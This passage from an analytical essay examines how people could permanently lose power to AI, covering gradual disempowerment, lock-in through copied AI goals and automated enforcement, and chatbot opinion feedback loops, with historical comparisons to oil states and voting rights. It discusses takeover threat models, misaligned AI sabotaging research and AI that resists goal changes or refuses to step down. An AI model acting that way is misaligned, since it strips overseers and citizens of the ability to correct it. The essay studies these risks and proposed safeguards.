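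Even people with good advice might be unable or unwilling to act on it. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight ways people could permanently lose power even if their superhuman AI advisers were not scheming against anyone. Some start with the people the AI systems serve, and others with the kind of alignment the systems have. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a simple example of the first kind, in which someone knowingly agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI system do whatever it wants.

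Commenters on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* tried to work out where the two sides disagreed. One possibility was that most people would never get an AI system that represented them, even if companies could build one at no extra cost. Another was that people would lose their influence even if everybody had one. These problems need different remedies, because a public programme could give everyone an AI representative without giving them bargaining power. In the imaginary country above, an honest adviser could have told every unemployed clerk that dropping the human review was bad for her, but her vote would still have been the only thing she could withhold from the minister.

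### A few rulers, or none

Davidson believes that if AI systems are aligned, the process will stop before it disempowers everybody. A few dozen people run the most powerful states and AI companies. Since they would have the means and the motive to keep control, he expects power to concentrate in their hands rather than pass to machines. He guesses that humanity as a whole losing power despite a technical solution to alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

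Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large organisations work. The person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the organisation than its master. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name. Kings once had a large say in the rates and could spend the revenue, but the king now has almost no say in either. Executives and presidents might similarly keep their titles while AI systems run everything under them.

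Another commenter answered that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. If AI followed the same course, it would first seize some countries by force, and others would then surrender to it, which looks more like a conventional AI takeover than like gradual disempowerment. The comparison with kings does show that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that rulers would fail to notice they were losing that power.

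Davidson's position is more plausible about those few dozen people, but it offers little comfort to anyone else. He accepts that states could lose their reason to consider citizens' interests once they no longer needed citizens' work, and that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated as a result. He also grants that this could happen through markets and cultural change, without anyone planning to seize power. Most people would have either unaccountable human rulers or no human rulers. They would have more chance of changing their situation under human rulers, who grow old, quarrel and sometimes change their minds.

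### How hard competition would push

A company can compete by letting AI do all the work while people still own it. Davidson therefore sees no reason why competition would require anyone to give wealth to machines. He also thinks competitive pressure would be manageable, because few companies and states lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and rivals who deal with one another repeatedly have reason to cooperate. Rivals could also use AI to help them reach and keep agreements.

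This objection works well against the claim that competition would strip people of their property, but less well against the claim that they would lose control of it. Davidson himself points out that an owner who never checks what the AI is doing may earn more than one who insists on understanding every decision. Owners who want to keep up will check less, and may eventually do no more than receive payments from a business they know nothing about. Many shareholders are already in that position and are not badly off, but they rely on auditors, courts and journalists who do understand the business, and AI might replace those people too.

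Rivals might also fail to agree even if they all wanted to. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* commented below Davidson's post that the parties have to divide the gains from cooperation, and there is often no obviously correct way to do so. Davidson described another obstacle in his own attempt at the opposing case. Suppose two countries want their AI systems to guarantee a treaty. Each system would have to inspect the other's code and training data to make sure nobody had hidden anything, but neither country would let the other's system in before inspecting it.

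That scenario has about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing, and they come to rely on AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the resources to worthless ends. Davidson found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still improbable. It assumes that the AI systems are somewhat misaligned but not trying to seize power. He suspects that this condition would not last, because millions of AI systems doing research would either fix the misalignment or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

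### Protest, conflict and second thoughts

Workers and voters are strangely passive in most versions of this argument. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the opposing feedback from people noticing what was happening, changing their minds and organising against it.

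Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than they were, since many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. People might also take sides for psychological reasons. Some would grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others would feel that AI was threatening their freedom and fight to get it back.

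He also doubts that people would lose their influence in every country. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Communist Party could restrict how AI spreads through Chinese society.

The outcome would depend heavily on how people interpreted events. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. In the same way, the expectation that AI is about to surpass humanity could cause an upheaval before any such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold after which AI transforms the world. The upheaval might even prevent the technological singularity. If enough people believed a warning about gradual disempowerment, their reaction could therefore stop it from coming true.

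Jedlička is right that these forces belong in the account, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and propose ways to slow the process. But the machine-breakers in his examples had little lasting success, as he acknowledges, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on the use of AI because the studios needed writers. A strike can't achieve much once employers have no use for the strikers, and a government with automated police doesn't have to worry that its officers will refuse to disperse a crowd. So the resistance that Jedlička expects would be most effective early on, when people had suffered least and had the least reason to revolt.

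Conflict would not necessarily restore people's influence either. Jedlička notes that a government that crushed a revolt could emerge stronger, and that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before a sudden revolution interrupted it. He presents his mechanisms to widen the range of futures people consider, not to predict which will happen.

### The pace of human change

The faster institutions could do without people, the less time people would have to respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast those abilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's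 *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and they note that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share this expectation. They also disagree with people who want to preserve every existing profession and procedure. They would rather find out whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

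If they are right about the pace, a hospital might still need its doctors for decades after AI became better than them at diagnosing patients. The doctors would keep their bargaining power during that time, and the public would have time to see what was happening elsewhere. Davidson similarly argues that people could understand a gradual problem much better once it had begun, and could use AI to help solve it.

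A slow pace doesn't refute an argument about gradual change, however. Some of the obstacles that protect people's jobs are rules and professional norms, which companies have an interest in weakening. The pace would also differ between industries. Advertising agencies might replace most of their staff long before courts or hospitals did, and the profits could then pay for lobbying to relax the rules in courts and hospitals. Extra time helps only if people use it while they still have influence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it.

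Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Reformers would need to choose carefully which delays to remove. Speeding up drug trials under a regulator who answers to the public would save lives without taking away anyone's say. But if an AI system were allowed to approve drugs because the regulator was too slow, that would be another step towards an institution that didn't need people.

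### What would follow if the argument were sound

Most of the premises are empirical. Historians and political scientists can study how much governments treat people well because they need them, and how much because of law, habit or conscience. Economists can measure whether AI is becoming cheaper than people in nearly every role, including those, such as nursing or judging, where many people would rather deal with a human. They can also measure how much a company or a state loses by keeping people in charge. The hardest question is whether protest, regulation and competition for votes would act faster than the feedback that reduces people's influence, and neither side has answered it so far.

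Whether the result would be bad depends partly on one's values. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI might turn out very well, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and nobody lets a ten-year-old make important decisions. Someone who cares only about how well people live could agree, but someone who shares Pettit's view of freedom could agree only if people were still able to contest the decisions and take them back.

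The argument leads most directly to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Many versions, but not all, would also involve domination. Pettit counts groups as agents, so a state or company that no longer had to answer to people would dominate them, however generous its benefits. A small group of people who controlled the AI systems would dominate everyone else even more clearly. But if markets and cultures simply drifted, and no person, organisation or machine could direct them, people would lose their influence without being dominated.

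Servitude is the least likely result, because Bales's Goldilocks zone depends on machines that still need human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once that need is gone. In the most extreme version of their argument, people could no longer obtain food or shelter, which would be incapacitation in Bales's sense. The argument supports regression only indirectly. A state that gained nothing from educated citizens would have less reason to pay for schools. But parents might still want their children to learn, and AI tutors could make teaching them very cheap.

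## What could make a bad arrangement permanent

People have often lost influence over their rulers and later won it back, so showing that AI could deprive people of influence isn't enough to show that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two conditions, both of which a bad arrangement must meet to be locked in. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic means of restoring it.

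Either condition can hold without the other. An occupied country has lost its influence, but it may still have allies, an exiled government and millions of people who know how to run it. Suppose instead that voters put an AI system in charge of their army, and the system obeys parliament. The voters have lost no influence so far, but if the system stopped obeying, they could not make it obey again.

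The second condition is hard to prove. Recovery that has not happened by some date could still happen later, and a low estimated chance of recovery does not mean that it is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent each possible way of recovering from it.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a trap that nobody can leave. A dictator who could free everyone tomorrow, but never will, is not trapped. MacAskill prefers the definition in "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can.) By that definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much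 less uncertain afterwards. Good constitutions can be locked in too, and a locked-in regime might keep changing within limits. The two-part definition is narrower and concerns the people at the bottom. Under it, the dictator's subjects are locked in because they have no realistic way out, even though the dictator could free them.

### How small the yearly risk would have to be

Suppose a regime has a probability *p* of being overturned each year, however long it has lasted. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the regime has an even chance of lasting about 69 years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.07%, and for a million years, about 0.00007%.

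Removing the largest cause of change would not make a regime permanent. Suppose the 1% consists of 0.4 percentage points from the deaths of leaders, 0.3 from soldiers and officials who disobey, 0.2 from foreign rivals, and 0.1 from blunders and disasters. A regime that eliminated death and disobedience would still face a risk of 0.3% a year, which gives it an even chance of lasting about 230 years. If it also eliminated its rivals, it would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. An argument for permanence therefore has to address every cause of change, including any that nobody has thought of.

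Still, 69 years is most of a lifetime, so many of the people living under an arrangement that lasted that long would die before it ended.

### What could keep an arrangement in place

Human institutions change partly because new people reinterpret their purpose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could prevent this. In MacAskill's summary of their argument, a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever, so it trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The power makes every military and police system obey the constitution, and has those systems stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in many places. As the working systems learn and change, the power loads an original copy to check that they have kept their goal, much as the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant if he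 were still alive.

Copying protects very well against physical loss. If there are ten copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. But every copy would share any flaw in the original. Even a perfectly preserved goal may not settle questions that its authors never considered. For example, James Madison would know what he meant by the freedom of the press, but not whether it covers a chatbot.

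The plan also requires engineers to pass a goal reliably from one generation of AI to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI will not help it trample on other countries. It describes a chain in which each system refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. Engineers already struggle to steer one system, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. The method would also suppress people's ability to modify an AI's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents.

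Death has often undone attempts to make a belief permanent. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died in 1558, and her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass the next year. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and put a copy in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime would have no successions. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a human ruler in place, and would give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, since they would be alive to enjoy the results. But colleagues could still overthrow a ruler who did not age.

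Rulers might also make their subjects loyal. If people could choose the preferences of the AI systems they built, and eventually of their children, a dictator could create a population that sincerely supported the regime and didn't need to be watched. MacAskill also worries that people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty. These possibilities are far more speculative than copying software.

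Automated enforcement needs less new technology. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting for them did not intervene. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. If machines watched everyone and carried out every order, there would be no police or soldiers who could choose to hold back. The regime would need only the few people who instructed the machines, or nobody if the instructions came from a constitution like the one above. Those few people could still fall out with one another.

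An arrangement can also persist because ending it would cost too much. Suppose an AI system that runs most of a country's services diverts 2% of national income each year to purposes nobody chose. Switching it off would cost 30% of national income a year for three years while people replaced those services. The country would take 45 years to recoup that loss, so voters might tolerate the system indefinitely, even though their grandchildren would be better off without it. If an independent backup cut the loss to 10% a year for three years, the country would recoup it in 15 years.

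*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation that depends on an AI system may have the legal authority and physical access to switch it off, yet be unable to do so in practice. Switching off one machine may also leave a process running across several companies and countries. But this is dependence rather than lock-in as long as people know how to build an alternative and are free to do so.

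Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that short-sighted governments could lose the expertise they need to reverse a bad arrangement. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and pulls analysts away from prevention, until the economist who could have forecast the next collapse resigns because of constant interruptions. Human judgement then seems slow and expensive, so officials hand more decisions to AI. Meanwhile, the systems keep pursuing the values they were built with, even after people's values have changed. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past a point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions, and rules that reserve attention for important problems, delay this to between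 25 and 35 years.

Those figures depend on the rates of decline that Sahoo built into the simulation, so they illustrate the argument rather than predict a date. Sahoo calls the loss irreversible mainly because rebuilding expertise would be expensive and rational institutions would spend the money on something else. That could delay recovery for a very long time, but not necessarily forever, because frightened governments sometimes pay for things that bring no return, and one country that had kept its experts could train experts for the others.

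### From ten years to a thousand

A regime would not need all of these protections from the start. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on.

Suppose a government has a 10% risk of falling in each term. If every term lasted ten years, it would have a 48% chance of lasting 70 years. If each term were twice as long as the one before, it would have the same 48% chance of lasting 1,270 years. If the risk also halved from one term to the next, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling. A government will eventually fall if its yearly risk stays constant, however small, but it may never fall if that risk shrinks fast enough.

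The decisive period could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks it may already have begun. The calculation depends on the assumption that holding power now makes it easier to hold power later. But long rule can also make rulers complacent and corrupt, although a regime run by AI might be less prone to both.

### Could people and chatbots lock in a belief?

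People who mistakenly believed that all was well would have no reason to fix a bad arrangement, even if they still could. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates how such a belief might become fixed without a ruler imposing it. A chatbot learns its users' opinions and repeats them back. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The chatbot then learns from their increased confidence, so everyone ends up counting the same evidence many times.

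In the mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one AI are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements of it and also consults the AI, which knows only what people have concluded. The AI gives each person's conclusion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain to miss the right answer if

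(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause failure. Above the threshold, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so early errors overwhelm later observations. A large population would not automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group.

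Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their equations imply that a false belief stays locked in only while trust between people and the AI remains above the threshold. If trust later fell below it, the recycled evidence would fade while the measurements kept accumulating, and the group would reach the right answer.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their own after consulting it. On all four topics, opinion converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had set in advance how much the simulated people trusted the authority, and gave them no new evidence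 about the world. Copies of one model may also agree more readily than real people would.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as it might if that version had learned from users' recent opinions. On their main measure, it did at all three switches. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

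Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates. Their measure also tracks the concepts people write about, which may be a poor guide to what they believe, since two users on opposite sides of an argument about abortion could use much the same concepts. And a narrower range of conversation is much less serious than a false belief that nobody can dislodge. Fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions both work against the feedback loop, but nobody has worked out whether they are strong enough to stop it. A randomised trial would be better evidence, and the researchers suggest one that uses a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers.

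### What might still overturn it

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century, partly because AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years, but he regards this kind of lock-in as a weak part of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He could point to no in-depth technical report on it, only to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote "AGI and Lock-in".

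An obvious objection to the idea that a bad arrangement could become permanent is that civilisation has always changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. This comparison shows that change can stop, but to show that it will, he needs reasons to expect each of the main causes of change to disappear.

Rivals can end a bad regime by conquering it or by showing its subjects a better way to live. MacAskill thinks a rapid surge in AI ability could turn one country's small lead into dominance over all the others. Even if it did not, defence might become so much easier than attack that every power kept its territory indefinitely, especially if groups settled separate star systems. In the past, defenders' advantages have been temporary. Castles protected their owners until attackers had good enough cannon, and a permanent stalemate would require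 that nobody ever invent an equivalent again. MacAskill's answer is that a civilisation might eventually discover everything it could discover, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure this had happened.

Checks against original copies would help limit drift in a regime's goals, and AI advisers that predicted events better would help its leaders avoid mistakes. However, a regime that prevented anyone from altering its constitution would have trouble fixing faults in it. A flaw that had been harmless for two centuries could then bring the regime down. Better technology would protect a regime from floods and epidemics, but by the arithmetic above, the combined risk from all such events would have to be tiny for the regime to last.

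Rulers could also end an arrangement on purpose. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect and give up power, but he thinks it unlikely, because dictators need never hear an opposing argument and the people who seek such positions are more likely than most to be narcissists or sadists. An AI with a fixed goal would have even less reason to step down. Deliberate reversal is more plausible early on, while many people still have a say. Aviation and nuclear power became safer because institutions learned from experience, but institutions might not learn fast enough about AI.

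MacAskill does not expect everything to be settled soon. His personal judgement is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance (the statistical spread) in how good the long-run future might be.

### Which outcome would be easiest to undo

Regression would usually be the easiest of the three outcomes to reverse, because there may be nobody with an interest in stopping the recovery. Every generation has to learn arithmetic from the beginning, so a country that had forgotten it could have numerate adults again in twenty years, as long as it still had a way to teach it.

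A second employer could end the servitude at the battery plant, but if a ruler or an AI system forces people to work, their servitude may last as long as that ruler or system dominates them.

Domination would be the hardest to undo, because whoever held power could use it to stay in power. Copied goals, rulers who never die and automated police would all help them do so.

### Keeping a way back

A definition of control helps in judging whether people could still reverse a bad arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It identifies four requirements: people must be able to set goals and change them later; they need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting; they need enough power and flexibility to deal with obstacles;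 and the parts of their organisation must have compatible goals.

On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the systems that supply their food. Control also comes in levels, so a town might lose its say over bus timetables but still be able to replace the bus company. The definition covers trivial losses as well as disastrous ones, but its requirements are a useful checklist. To take back a power grid from an AI system, citizens would have to notice what was wrong and agree on something better. They would also need enough engineers, and ministries that did not obstruct one another. Losing the ability to change goals would be the worst of these failures, because people who kept that ability could at least decide to repair the others.

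*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) recommends that humans keep authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources and any expansion of AI systems' own power. No single opaque system or office should be able to release irreversible power. Requiring several approvals helps only if they can fail separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that checks may fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption, so three reviewers who consult the same AI may be little better than one. It also recommends keeping independent backups, retaining expertise and having practical ways to take back delegated authority.

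Sahoo would go further and make government deliberately less efficient. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of institutions that work on prevention. People would have to deliberate on the most important decisions even if AI could decide better, because the ability to deliberate fades without use. Different regions and generations would have separate forums for debating values, and limits on capital flows and corporate political speech would stop economic trouble from spreading to politics. These measures would be expensive, and countries without them might move faster. The supermajority rule, which protects budgets from politicians, would also make them harder for voters to correct.

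People may get better terms with AI by acting early, whatever safeguards they choose. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent and has less to lose from conflict. If so, people should track both AI's capability and how much it still depends on humans for labour, chips and electricity. They should also set up any means of binding AI to future terms while they can still halt the transition, because a later agreement would reflect AI's stronger bargaining position. Only those who control something AI cannot get elsewhere would have leverage, so most countries may have none.

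Binding AI permanently would be a form of lock-in. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a technique for locking respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI systems could also lock in malicious principles. MacAskill observes that it can seem reckless not to entrench one's values if fascists might otherwise take over, but fascists can reason the same way about their opponents. One compromise is to entrench only people's ability to change course. Germany's constitution does something similar by forbidding amendments that would abolish democracy while leaving most other matters to later majorities. If an AI system enforced such a rule, somebody would still have to decide what counted as abolishing democracy, and people would need the power to overrule the system on that question too.

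## Historical cases: oil states, mass armies and lost skills

If governments look after people mainly because they need them, then governments that needed people less should have treated them worse. Oil states come closest to testing this, because a ruler who sells enough oil abroad can pay for a government without taxing anyone. Wars that required mass armies also test the idea, because they made governments need people more.

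### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a country whose government depends largely on such income a "rentier state". In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of national income. He also allowed for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been five years earlier.

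Countries that relied more on oil still tended to be less democratic. In Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports came to about 45% of national income, and Ross estimated that reliance on that scale lowered a country's democracy score by 1.5 points. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people, and most of the proceeds go to them rather than to the state.

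The estimated harm was much greater in poor countries. A country of twenty million people that began to export $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points over five years if its income had been $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if its income had been $8,000.

Ross's tests of why this happens support the theory less strongly. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, as he expected, but allowing for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Allowing for government spending, which can buy off discontent, shrank it by 7%, and allowing for military spending shrank it by 6%. The measures are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. Ross also reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used a method that essentially compares each country with itself over time.

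In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) made that kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to decline in eight countries and increase in 19, and they saw no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries are uninformative. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did so as late as 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Countries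 with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often.

Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the country-by-country comparison. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so the oil states fell behind.

Their reply is persuasive about the timing, though they admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. The effect is modest. In their preferred model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by between one and five points out of 100, depending on whether the change is dated to 1980 or 1984. They also cite research in which oil keeps dictatorships in power but has no average effect on existing democracies. The oil evidence suggests that rulers who don't need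 taxpayers can more easily refuse to share power, but we can learn much less from it about whether AI would take power from voters who already have it, as in France or Japan.

There are exceptions even among dictatorships. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning in which Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Dunning argues that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear elections. Rapid growth from AI could have the same effect if the government received enough of the money.

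The oil effect might not recur with AI, because private companies own the leading AI systems, whereas the oil effect appeared only after states had taken most of the profits for themselves. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would be less independent than Kuwait's, but the restraint would come from the companies, whose interests might differ from those of its citizens.

### Are the citizens of rich oil states free?

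*Position*, the paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares a future AI economy to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of these countries live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have free schools and hospitals and many have government jobs. Kuwaitis have these things too and pay no income tax. So rulers who hardly need money from their citizens have often been generous to them.

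The case studies that Ross reviewed suggest a reason. Governments spend oil money on their citizens to relieve pressure for a say in how the country is run, so they still have something to fear from them. Oil states have also depended heavily on small groups of workers. In the last months of 1978, strikers in Iran's oilfields cut off most of the country's exports, and the shah fled in January 1979.

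Kuwaitis are not free in Pettit's sense, however well they live. Their parliament used to be the most assertive in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. Because the benefits come with citizenship, a Kuwaiti keeps them only as long as the government allows.

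Norwegians also live partly on oil, but they had a well-established democracy before they found it in 1969, and they can vote out the government that manages it. Norway is an imperfect test, because its fuel exports were only about 13% of national income in 1995 and the state kept taxing people heavily. But it supports the case for taxing AI while citizens still have the influence to insist on it.

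The Gulf states still need workers, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. In Qatar, foreigners outnumber citizens by about seven to one. For decades, foreign workers lived in conditions close to servitude: they could not change jobs without their employer's permission, and in some countries they could not leave the country without it either. Although the states badly needed these workers as a group, the workers had little protection because the states could deport anyone who complained and easily recruit a replacement. People competing with AI for jobs might therefore lose their bargaining power well before employers could do without them.

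### Why elites shared the vote

In 1918, having conscripted millions of men for the First World War, Britain gave the vote to the roughly 40% of men who didn't already have it and to most women over 30. Many accounts of how ordinary people gained political power emphasize times like this, when rulers needed or feared them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could have offered the poor money instead and kept all the power, but the poor would have had little reason to believe that the payments would continue.

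Suppose farm labourers can threaten a revolt only about one year in ten, when the harvest fails. Landowners promise them 10 a year to stay quiet but have no reason to pay once the danger has passed, so the labourers can expect an average of only 1 a year. If they think a successful revolt would bring them 5 a year, they will revolt. But if they expect to gain 6 a year from having the vote, because it would let them set taxes themselves, they will accept the vote instead. The landowners will grant it because they would rather lose 6 a year than lose everything in a revolt.

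This works only if the landowners cannot easily take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains how people win rights better than how they keep them. An elite with an automated army would not need to make concessions to anybody new.

The need for soldiers has not reliably brought political rights. The Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of people in the Second World War without offering them free elections. Southern US states kept most Black citizens from voting until 1965, although Black soldiers had fought in both world wars. Some groups have also gained rights without being needed as soldiers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no need to conscript them and no reason to fear they would revolt.

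### War and taxes on the rich

The evidence about taxes is more systematic. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass warfare created demand for heavier taxes on the wealthy. According to Good Authority, a political science site, their related work on inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries found that mass warfare influenced these taxes more than the arrival of electoral democracy did. Juliana Londoño Vélez similarly found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served led to substantial increases in the top income tax rate, while democracy did not, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

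Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass wars increased taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This suggests that AI fortunes would be harder to tax later, when their owners would have more money to resist.

It is unclear whether governments taxed the rich because they needed soldiers to cooperate or because voters thought it fair. Scheve and Stasavage favour the second explanation. According to *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of their later book, people thought that since the state had conscripted the labour of the poor, it should also conscript the wealth of the rich. If fairness was decisive, people might be able to make a similar argument even if they are no longer needed. For example, they could say that AI companies owe the public a share of their profits because they trained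 their systems on what the public wrote. That argument would achieve much less if bargaining power was decisive.

What happened after the mass armies disbanded is at least as relevant to AI. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973. The top rate of US income tax fell from 91% in the early 1960s to 37% today. The fall had other causes, such as the ease of moving money abroad, but it fits the review's account of support for these taxes fading along with memories of the wars. People in both countries kept the vote, however, since taking it away from millions of people is harder and more dangerous than changing a tax rate in a budget.

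The vote may be worth less without other kinds of bargaining power. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income but has no consistent effect on inequality. Both governments also still needed workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing conscripts, so the survival of the vote does not show that it would last if they needed no workers or taxpayers either.

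### Did Tasmanians lose skills?

The best-known case of a whole society losing skills is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When European explorers arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that isolation had caused the Tasmanians to lose some of their more complex skills. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards, and fish bones at around the same time. Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them.

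In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or experiment, and a large group will include more of these people. Let α be the amount by which a typical copy falls short, β the spread in the quality of the copies, and *N* the number of learners. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

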